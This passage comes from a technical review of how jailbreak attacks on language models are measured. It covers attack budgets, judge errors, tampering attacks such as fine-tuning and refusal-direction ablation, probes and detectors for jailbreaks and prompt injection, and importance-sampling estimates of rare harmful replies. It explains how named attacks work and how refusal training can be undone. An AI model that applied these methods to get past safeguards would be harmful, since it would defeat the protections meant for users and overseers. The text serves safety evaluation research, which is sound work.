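| Ministral 8B | 23.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.7 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3 mini | 54.5 | 45.6 |

Five of the six models improved and Phi-3 mini got slightly worse. The size of the improvement is less certain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports an overall improvement of 2.12 times, but its averages, 22.1 and 55.6 tokens, imply about 2.5. For Llama 3.1, it reports that 71% of replies matched exactly and that the average shared opening was 53 tokens. If the replies ran to the full 256 tokens, that average would be at least 182. The two measurements may come from different sets of replies.

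Even with these corrections, the same attack can give slightly different results on different hardware.

### How much effort each attack gets

Someone attacking a chatbot can usually write whatever they like, so a fair comparison can't limit the size of the change, as tests of image classifiers do, and has to limit effort instead. AdversariaLLM records three measures of effort: the number of queries to the model, the time taken, and the number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOPs. Processing a text takes roughly

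$C \approx 2NL$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $L$ the number of tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, that is 1.6 trillion.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for FLOPs as the common unit for comparing attacks. An attack's running time can vary by orders of magnitude with the hardware, while the number of operations stays the same. FLOPs also cover every part of an attack, including gradient steps and calls to an attacker model or a judge.

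AdversariaLLM also separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling replies to it. Most of GCG's effort goes into finding the prompt. Best-of-N (BoN) hardly searches at all, and instead makes small random changes to a request and sends many versions until one works. A single total would hide this difference, which matters if the target's operator notices and blocks repeated attempts.

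*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target model rather than operations. Every black-box attack has to make these calls, whereas outsiders can't know how many operations a closed model performs. Providers also limit the number of calls and may suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests. *Fair ASR* tested 11 attacks on the same HarmBench requests and tracked their success as the number of calls increased. TAP, which uses an attacker model to develop promising prompts, did better than BoN at first.

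| Target model | Calls allowed per request | TAP | BoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 85.0% | 54.5% |

On Llama, TAP is the stronger attack after five calls, but BoN is stronger after 100. If one study reported TAP at five calls and another reported BoN at 100, their results would differ by 35.5 points, mostly because of the different call budgets. The ranking also depends on the target model, since TAP is still well ahead of BoN on GPT-4o after 100 calls.

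Counting only calls to the target can also understate the work an attack requires. ReNeLLM reached an average success rate of 98.7% with 3.9 target calls per request, but it may call its attacker model many times before it sends anything to the target. For this reason, He and colleagues count the attacker model's calls separately. The right unit depends on who is attacking. Someone using a commercial product may run out of permitted calls, while someone with a downloaded model is more likely to run out of computing time.

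*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead runs each attack with the settings from its original paper. Its system turns papers into working code, and it reports reproducing 30 published attacks, usually with success rates close to the original ones. The original settings are the right choice for checking whether a published result holds up, but they leave the attacks with unequal budgets, so the paper also plots success against the average number of tokens per query.

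### When two success rates can be compared

Even two correctly calculated success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They liken failing the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

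The main example in the AdversariaLLM paper is a 2023 study of Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings used to sample the reply. The study reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective. But the new method sampled eight replies per request under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392. GCG was scored on one reply per request, generated from the prompt at its last search step. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of success, 392 replies would have a 98% chance of including at least one success.

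Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the sampling settings themselves made harmful replies more likely. On 100 requests to two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20% under nearly all the settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with the temperature. This can happen because the same 20% average can come from different patterns. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the best of 49 is still 20%. But if every request has a 20% chance, nearly all of them succeed at least once in 49 attempts. Raising the temperature moved the models towards the second pattern by giving more requests a small chance of success and lowering the chance for many others.

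So a new jailbreak needs to do better than sending the plain request equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 unaltered requests from an earlier benchmark, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the benchmark's own study had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, under a different judge. However, many of the benchmark's requests were hardly harmful, such as one about the subscription model of adult websites, so the 83% partly reflects questions that the model had no good reason to refuse.

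Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, using 50 more clearly harmful requests and the default temperature of a popular program for running models. Llama 2 7B complied with none of the requests when asked once. After 100 attempts at each, a language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes. This is better evidence for the strength of the plain-request baseline, although nobody had checked the judge's accuracy against human labels. AdversariaLLM users can run the same baseline by sending unaltered requests and sampling many replies to each.

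Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna 7B by changing how many replies each could collect per request. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies, while DeepInception, which embeds the request in a fictional story, succeeded 32% of the time with only one. When both could collect up to five, DeepInception reached 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change. With only 50 requests per test, Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their differences are statistically significant, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise.

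The judge can change a ranking just as much. One attack in the study translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the replies back. It had the highest success rate of the eight attacks, 96.0%, when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model scored the replies. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

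Using the same judge for every model doesn't by itself make their success rates comparable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each produce harmful replies to half of the requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. Yet it understates the success rate for one model at 46% and overstates it for the other at 60%. This can happen if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds this kind of shift in practice, with judges becoming less reliable when the attack or the target model changes.

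Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack. JudgeZoo makes it easy to score the same replies with several judges and see where they disagree, but people have to read the replies to tell which judge is right. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) gave nearly all its attacks the same budget of 512 replies per request, and its human reviewers found that automated judges had overestimated success rates by up to 213%. An error of that size would turn a true rate of 20% into a reported 63%.

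## Do attacks on the model's internals predict attacks by prompt?

If Panickssery was right that behaviours easy to trigger inside a model are also easy to trigger by prompt, a developer could run an internal attack in seconds instead of searching for jailbreaks for hours. To test this, researchers have to attack many models in both ways and compare the success rates, because one model gives only a single pair of rates, which can't show whether the two rise and fall together.

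In 2025, Beyer and colleagues looked for tests that need little compute and predict how well a model resists a large set of text attacks. The same year, Che and colleagues asked whether changing a model's activations or weights reveals weaknesses that a new prompt attack might later exploit.

### Seconds instead of half an hour

Beyer and colleagues combined six text attacks into what they call a synthetic red-teamer, which produces 727 candidate prompts for each harmful request.

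| Attack | Source of the prompts | Candidates per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token search guided by gradients | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | A model trained to write suffixes like those GCG finds | 200 |
| Human jailbreaks | Templates written by people | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | 100 |
| BEAST | Search for likely suffix tokens, without gradients | 40 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by an attacker model | 25 |

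They ran all of this on 300 requests and 33 open-weight models, for more than 7 million attempts. Each model answered each candidate once. A request counted as broken if both HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 judged at least one of the 727 replies, the same one, to be harmful. Requiring both to agree reduces false successes. But if both wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless replies, independently for each reply, about half of all requests would still count as broken by mistake.

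The researchers then tried three low-compute tests on the same models: the plain request, prefilling (the plain request plus the start of a reply that agrees to it) and the embedding attack.

| Test | Time per request | Time for 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Six text attacks | 1,731 seconds | About 6 days |
| Embedding attack | About 5 seconds | About 25 minutes |
| Prefilling | About 1 second | About 5 minutes |
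| Plain request | About 1 second | About 5 minutes |

These times are for one Nvidia H100, a processor made for data centres. The embedding attack is roughly 350 times faster than the six text attacks, and the plain request is more than 1,700 times faster.

### A straight line or the right order

A test that takes little compute can be useful if it predicts the success rate of attacks that take more, or even if it only ranks the models in the right order. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well the two rankings agree. Both equal 1 for a perfect match. The invented figures below show how the two correlations can disagree.

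| Model | Plain requests | Embedding attack | Six text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 65% | 60% |
| C | 3% | 97% | 95% |
| D | 40% | 92% | 100% |

Plain requests put the four models in exactly the right order, but their rates are bunched near zero and say little about how far apart the models are. Their Pearson correlation with the text attacks is only 0.61. The embedding attack follows the text attacks closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99, but it swaps C and D. Spearman's formula for $n$ models without ties is

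$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The swap gives two differences of 1, so the embedding attack scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, while plain requests score 1.

Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, from families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Plain requests usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models where the text attacks almost always succeeded. The linear correlation with text-attack success was therefore small, but plain requests ranked the models best of the three tests.

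| Test, across model families | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Embedding attack | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Prefilling | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Kendall's correlation compares the models in pairs. A value of 0.83 means that, if there are no ties, the same model is more robust to both plain requests and the text attacks in about 92% of pairs. The study doesn't label the last two rows. The labels here follow the order in which it introduces the methods, and they fit its conclusion that prefilling is generally the weakest test.

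The study's summary also includes a linear correlation of 0.87, but doesn't identify the test or comparison that produced it. The figure almost certainly belongs to the embedding attack, because the two best results in the summary are for plain requests and embedding attacks, and plain requests had a poor linear fit across model families. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, plain requests had a linear correlation of 0.62, lower than both other tests, although they again ranked the models at least as well as those tests did.

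How well plain requests rank models depends on how many the tester sends. The embedding attack ranked the models better with fewer than 50 requests, and plain requests did better from about 50 upwards. If a model complies with 2% of plain harmful requests, a tester who sends 20 has a 67% chance of seeing no successes and being unable to tell it from a model that never complies. With 300 requests, that chance falls to 0.2%. Beyer and colleagues point out that testers will need more requests as models get more robust.

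They also tried using the tests to guide safety training. They trained Llama 3 8B by circuit breaking for between 1 and 300 steps and attacked the model at several points. The results of all three tests correlated with those of the six text attacks, so a developer could use the tests to decide when to stop training, without running six days of attacks on each checkpoint. The study is less clear about which test worked best here. According to the main text, plain requests ranked the checkpoints significantly better, but according to the caption of the matching figure, all the tests had similar correlations.

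The result only partly supports Panickssery's hypothesis. An internal attack predicted the success of text attacks, but it ranked models no better than plain requests, which require no access to the weights. Two of the four authors, Schwinn and Günnemann, helped to develop the embedding attack, so the team had no obvious reason to favour plain requests. The correlations may still be somewhat too high for all three tests, because the tests and the attacks they were meant to predict used the same 300 requests and the same judges. If some of those requests are barely harmful, a model may comply with them in both the tests and the attacks.

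An embedding attack can also be too strong to predict anything, as Schwinn and colleagues' unlimited version was. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack that adjusts the embeddings of the words already in the prompt. The attack's success rate was nearly the same on four models, while the success rates of three competing attacks varied much more between models on the same requests. Beyer and colleagues list settings for the plain and prefilled requests but not for the embedding attack, so another team using it as a predictor would have to find a suitable strength itself.

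### Sixty-five models trained to forget

Engineers design a structure to hold several times the load they expect, because they can't foresee every load. Che and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. Since testers can't try every prompt, Che and colleagues propose testing models with stronger attacks than any prompt, by tampering with activations or weights.

They started from Llama 3 8B and applied eight unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They tested each model on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology with dangerous uses, and measured an attack's success by how much it raised the model's accuracy.

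The five input attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt (an older gradient search), BEAST, a modified PAIR and one handwritten prompt. Each had to use a single text for all the questions, because a text fitted to one question might force the model to pick the right letter.

The six tampering attacks were:

- a perturbation of the embeddings
- a perturbation of the activations at layer 5
- pruning, which removes the 15% of weights that matter least
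- fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers
- fine-tuning on the same kind of papers with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights

The table shows the best checkpoint from each method, chosen for forgetting the biology while staying useful.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
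| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so most of these models seem to have forgotten nearly everything. The input attacks mostly fail to recover the knowledge, but tampering brings much of it back. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 texts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. One update is far too little to teach a model the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. TAR resisted tampering best, but its model had trouble writing fluent text.

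Che and colleagues say that all these fine-tuning runs took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step result.

### Three patterns behind eleven attacks

The results form a table of 65 models by 11 attacks. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find a few underlying patterns that reproduce most of the variation in the table, and three patterns explained 89% of it. One pattern would have been enough if every attack exposed the same weakness to a different degree, while nearly all 11 would have been needed if the attacks had nothing in common.

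Some of this is unsurprising, because the input attacks resemble each other. Their success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with each other and with the input attacks. The strongest pattern mainly separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from the rest.

Four of the tampering attacks tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks: embedding perturbation, activation perturbation, pruning, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning behaved much like the input attacks that don't use gradients. Neither involves biology or a search for prompts, but a plausible explanation for the similarity is that both measure how easily a slight disturbance undoes the unlearning, and a prompt is also a slight disturbance.

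The researchers also measured how much tampering attacks improve predictions for a tester who already has results from some input attacks. They fitted a linear model to predict the success of the best input attack, and tested it each time on an unlearning method left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation was 0.77 using only input attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks didn't improve predictions of the average input attack's success, for which other input attacks were already the best predictors.

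### What makes an estimate conservative

A conservative estimate errs on the side of caution. An engineer's conservative estimate of a bridge's strength is too low, and a conservative estimate of a model's vulnerability is too high. Che and colleagues took the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks on each model and compared it with the best of the five input attacks:

$\max(T_{\text{LoRA}}, T_{\text{full}}) \ge \max(I_1, \ldots, I_5)$

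Here $T$ and $I$ are the gains in accuracy from the tampering and input attacks. The inequality held for 64 of the 65 models.

All five input attacks were public, and the team knew them when it designed the study. For a harder test, the team used an attack from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that only the authors affiliated with the institute could access. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so the number of exceptions rose from one to five. The correlations also got weaker, although pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning still predicted the attack's success. Sixty out of 65 is a good result for an attack that most of the team had never seen, but the inequality is only an observed regularity and may not hold for the next attack.

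The estimate is also very loose. On the model with representation rerouting, the best input attack gained 2 points and the best tampering attack gained 40. From the tampering result alone, a developer could conclude only that input attacks would probably gain 40 points or less. Models can also rank differently under the two kinds of attack. Representation noising held up better than RMU against input attacks (a gain of 1 point, compared with 8) but worse against tampering (36, compared with 31). Fine-tuning gives a cautious upper estimate, but milder forms of tampering better predict which models are more vulnerable to input attacks.

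How well the attacks predicted results also depended on the task. Attacks measured on WMDP-Bio did little to predict results on UK AISI's own test of hazardous biology once the researchers controlled for the models' ordinary WMDP-Bio scores. Pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

### Nine models trained to refuse

Unlearning and refusal are different safeguards, so Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks. They used nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, eight tuned to refuse harmful requests and one tuned to comply with everything. Fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on the eight models tuned to refuse. They did worse on the model tuned to comply, which already refused few requests before any attack.

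This time there was no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks, which Che and colleagues attribute to the sample size. Nine models are too few to tell a strong relationship from none. For nine independent models, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a usual 95% interval of about −0.25 to 0.87. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prediction for refusal training, the safeguard that most jailbreaks target. Three patterns explained 96% of the variation here, but this is less impressive than the 89% because nine models can produce at most eight patterns.

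Che and colleagues also report, with less caution, that tampering attacks on the same nine models correlate well with Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The small sample makes this correlation just as uncertain. Cascade also tended to beat the tampering attacks, so they didn't give a conservative estimate of what it could do. This is a serious gap because any chatbot user can continue a conversation over several turns.

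### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

The correlations may exist simply because some models have had more safety training than others, which could make them more resistant to every attack, whatever each attack does inside the model. Predictions would be more reliable if different attacks changed the same internal features, because a test of those features would then also cover attacks that don't exist yet. Researchers disagree on whether different attacks do change the same features.

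Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found signs that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. They took harmful requests with and without a given type of jailbreak, recorded the activations at the last token of the instruction, and averaged the differences. This average, called a jailbreak vector, represents how that type of jailbreak shifts the model's internal state. They computed vectors for a range of effective jailbreaks, including role-play, poems and the meaningless suffixes that GCG generates.

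The vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for requests in Italian that didn't work as jailbreaks, were much less similar to the rest. The researchers then subtracted each vector while the model answered 20 previously successful prompts of each type. The table shows how many still worked, averaged over all the vectors.

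| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

A vector made from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the others. Most of the vectors also pointed away from the direction that represents harmfulness, which suggests that jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from the vectors, they became much less effective in three of the models, though still more effective than random vectors. Removing it made hardly any difference in MPT 7B, so the vectors must also work in some other way in that model.

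The fact that the same fix works on different jailbreaks doesn't prove that they work the same way, though. Subtracting any of these vectors may make the model represent every request as more harmful, so that it refuses regardless of how the jailbreak works. How much a jailbreak suppressed the model's representation of harmfulness also didn't match its success rate. Poems were among the jailbreaks that suppressed it most, but they worked only a third of the time on Vicuna 13B. The intervention also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test by 16 points, so Qwen's nearly perfect score in the table may be partly due to damage to the model.

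Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict from the last token of the prompt whether the jailbreak would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time in all five models, and more than 80% of the time in three, on attack methods seen in training.

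The probes' accuracy often fell below the 50% expected from guessing when they were tested on a jailbreak method left out of their training. For linear probes, average accuracy ranged from 41% in Qwen2.5 7B to 79% in Ministral 8B, which has had little safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features, and that these features are non-linear, meaning that no single direction in activation space captures them. They tested whether the features are non-linear by shifting activations towards what a probe associated with successful jailbreaks. Using a small neural network as the probe raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, while using a linear probe raised it only to 28%.

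The accuracy figures don't fully support the claim about distinct features. A probe that had learned nothing relevant should be right about half the time on balanced data. An accuracy of 41% may instead mean that the probe's cut-off was in the wrong place, for instance because the new attack succeeds much more or less often than the ones in training. Such a probe could still rank the prompts correctly. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that universal features might exist that their probes couldn't detect.

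The two studies measured different things and could both be right. Ball and colleagues compared each request with and without a jailbreak and kept only jailbreaks that worked, so their vectors contain whatever successful jailbreaks have in common. Kirch and colleagues compared prompts that succeeded with prompts that failed, and most of those prompts contained a jailbreak. If failed jailbreaks make a request look less harmful just as successful ones do, that shift won't help a probe tell success from failure. The factors that determine whether a jailbreak works may well differ between methods.

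### Signs of an attack, whether or not it works

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of attacks in *MECHAUDIT-40*. They chose five methods from each of eight categories, including multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoned document stores and backdoors planted in training. They ran all 40 on five open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and recorded 100,000 pairs of activations, each pair from the same task with and without the attack.

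They then held out one attack method at a time and used a classifier to predict its category from the activations alone. The classifier was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight categories. Attacks in the same category therefore leave similar traces, which differ from those of other categories. The pattern was spread across many layers, and the layer with the largest change varied between models.

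Guo and colleagues also built a detector that scores each prompt separately. It caught 81.1% of attacks by methods it hadn't seen, with false alarms on 0.70% of harmless inputs, and 78.1% when they held out a whole category. Kirch and colleagues' study found poor results on held-out attacks, but this detector has an easier task. Part of its score measures how far an input lies from ordinary ones, so attacks that are unusual in entirely different ways can set it off. An alarm also means only that someone is attacking the model, not that the attack will succeed. The recordings include failed attempts, and on GPT-OSS-20B only 18% of valid attempts succeeded.

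When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than it catches attacks. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, the detector would catch about 81 and raise about 700 false alarms. The attackers in the study also didn't know about the detector and didn't try to avoid it.

These three studies are only moderately encouraging for anyone who wants to predict jailbreaks from internal tests. Jailbreaks seem to have something in common inside the model, which would explain why a rough internal disturbance gives some indication of how vulnerable the model is to prompt attacks in general. But if success also depends on features specific to each method, an internal test could miss a weakness to a new kind of jailbreak.

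### TamperBench

To test further whether attacks on a model's internals predict attacks by prompt, researchers need tampering attacks that work the same way on every model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source toolkit for this. A user names a model and a list of attacks, and one script runs the attacks and scores the result for harmfulness and usefulness. The toolkit also includes seven defences that a developer can apply to a model before attacking it.

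Its main advantage is that it searches for good attack settings instead of using fixed ones. Settings that work well on one model may work badly on another, which makes the second model look more robust than it is. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each of nine attacks on each of 21 models. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search can produce models that comply with every request but are of little use to an attacker. One version of Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

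StrongREJECT scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, taking into account how specific and convincing each reply was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak. Defences made little difference against full-strength attacks. Booster, a defence tuned against a weakened attack, cut that attack's score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength version still scored at least 0.82.

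The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had average scores of 0.82 to 0.85 under malicious attacks. These scores are so close that they could hardly predict which model is easier to jailbreak by prompt. The embedding attack had a milder effect on models of this size, so it could be a more useful predictor, as in the study by Beyer and colleagues, if its scores vary from model to model.

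TamperBench contains no prompt attacks, so it can't show on its own whether internal attacks predict them. To test this, a researcher could run text attacks from a toolbox such as AdversariaLLM on the same models and score both sets of replies with the same judge. The shared judge matters because studies of internal attacks often define success in their own way. *Activation Surgery* (2026), which describes one such attack, omits any numerical comparison with prompt jailbreaks partly for this reason. In one of its categories, allowing up to three tries per request raised the success rate from 39.8% to 69.1%, though the answers were not necessarily more useful.

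### From many models to one

Both prediction studies provide less evidence than their model counts suggest. The 65 models in the study by Che and colleagues come from eight training runs and one published model, all based on Llama 3 8B. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are nearly the same model, so the effective sample size is closer to nine than to 65. Che and colleagues recognise this and don't treat their p-values as formal tests. Beyer and colleagues use a more varied sample, with 24 published models from several families, but many of these are variants of Llama or Mistral, and the rest of the sample consists of checkpoints from their own training of Llama 3 8B.

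The models are also small. Beyer and colleagues tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and say the results need checking on larger ones. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families. This doesn't show whether tampering still predicts prompt attacks at that size.

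Even a strong correlation across models leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one of them. With a linear correlation of 0.87, the typical error of a prediction is

$\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2} \approx 0.49$

times the spread between models. If the models' success rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, predictions will typically miss by about 15. A model with a predicted rate of 40% could easily have a true rate of 25% or 55%.

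The correlation may also weaken once developers train for the low-compute test. A model trained to refuse every plain harmful request might still comply with a role-play prompt. Beyer and colleagues included continuous adversarial training, which hardens a model against perturbed embeddings, and the results of all three low-compute tests still correlated with those of the text attacks, but they compared only four checkpoints. A developer who uses such a test to choose among 20 checkpoints should still run the full text attacks on the one she plans to release.

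## Estimating rare harmful outputs with a steered model

A correlation across many models gives only a rough prediction for any one of them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe a more direct method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They steer a model into giving harmful replies, then use those replies to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them.

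### Why ordinary sampling misses rare outputs

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain request once in every 10,000 tries. A tester who sends the request 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing only harmless replies. If a million users send it, about 100 of them will get a harmful reply.

Ordinary sampling, also called Monte Carlo estimation, is a slow way to measure such a rate. For a true rate $p$ and $k$ replies, its typical relative error is

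$\sqrt{(1-p)/(pk)}$

To estimate a failure rate of $p$ = 0.0001 with a relative standard error of 10%, a tester needs about a million replies to a single request. Published tests usually use far fewer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

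Angell and colleagues sent five open-weight models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. For each request, they compared 10,000 randomly sampled replies with the single reply the model gives when it always picks the highest-scoring token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
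| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these successes may be judge errors, which add up over 10,000 replies. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge rarely makes such errors, at least on Olmo's refusals. An informal manual review of the repeated-sampling test by Nguyen and colleagues found a success rate of 42%, compared with the judge's 50%, so most of those successes seem to have been real.

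### A source of harmful replies

To get harmful replies more often, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by partly ablating its refusal direction, which they find by the method of Arditi and colleagues. At every layer and token, the copy's activations become

$x' = x - \lambda(\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 (no change) and 1 (full ablation). With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the activation (2.5, 0.7) from the earlier toy example becomes (1.25, 0.7).

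They often use less than full ablation because the copy has to stay close to the original model. To help keep it close, they can also blend the two models' token probabilities at every step, or have the copy write only the start of the reply and let the original model finish it.

To choose the three settings, the researchers generate trial replies to a tenth of the requests, using random combinations of the settings. They then pick the combination that makes the harmful replies most likely, giving more weight to replies that the original model would plausibly write. They use one combination per model for all requests.

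### From steered replies to a probability

The copy gives harmful replies far too often, so each reply needs a weight that corrects for this. The weight is the reply's probability under the original model, $p(x)$, divided by its probability under the steered copy, $q(x)$. This technique is called importance sampling, and the estimate for one request is

$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$

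where $h$ is 1 if the judge counts the reply as harmful and 0 if not.

A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is the product of the ratios between the original model's token probabilities and the copy's. Suppose the original model starts a reply with "Sure" with probability 0.001 and the copy does so with probability 0.5, a ratio of 0.002. If the next token has probability 0.2 in the original and 0.8 in the copy, its ratio is 0.25. If the two models agree on every later token, the weight of the whole reply is 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.0005. The copy produces this reply 2,000 times as often as the original does, so each occurrence counts as 1/2,000 of a reply.

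Now suppose that 200 of 1,000 replies from the copy are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The other 800 count as zero. The estimate for the original model is

$\frac{200 \times 0.0005}{1{,}000} = 0.0001$

or one harmful reply in 10,000. With 1,000 replies from the original model itself, the tester would have had a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones at all.

The 20% figure, like those from tampering attacks, describes an altered model that no user of the product will encounter. The 0.0001 is the probability that the unaltered model gives a harmful reply to this request under these sampling settings. This calculation doesn't assume that internal attacks and prompts exploit the same weakness, because the importance weights correct exactly for the steering, on average over many runs. It does require that the steered copy be able to produce every harmful reply the original could give.

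The method also requires the probability of each reply under both the original and steered models. Angell and colleagues need the model's weights to steer it, but they suggest that a tester might eventually need only token probabilities and the ability to supply the start of a reply.

### When a few replies carry the estimate

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run. In the example, the 200 harmful replies could all have weights close to 0.0005. The average would be almost the same if 198 of them had a weight of 0.0001 and the other two had 0.04, but those two replies would supply 80% of the estimate.

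If such replies turn up twice per run on average, about one run in seven contains none of them, and its estimate is only 0.00002. A run with four of them gives 0.00018. The effective sample size shows the problem:

$n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\sum w_i\right)^2 / \sum w_i^2$

The effective sample size is 200 if all the harmful replies have equal weights. With the two large weights, it falls to about 3, so the run is about as informative as three equally weighted harmful replies.

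Long replies make uneven weights more likely. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that even modest differences between the two models' probabilities at each token multiply over a reply. If the original model were 5% more likely than the copy to choose each of 100 tokens, the weight would be about 130.

Letting the original model finish the reply helps because the ratio for each of those tokens is exactly 1. Blending the two models' probabilities limits the ratios for the steered tokens. If each steered token is drawn from an equal mix of the two, no ratio can exceed 2, so ten steered tokens can produce a weight of at most 1,024. Over 100 steered tokens, the limit would be 2^100, which is too high to be useful.

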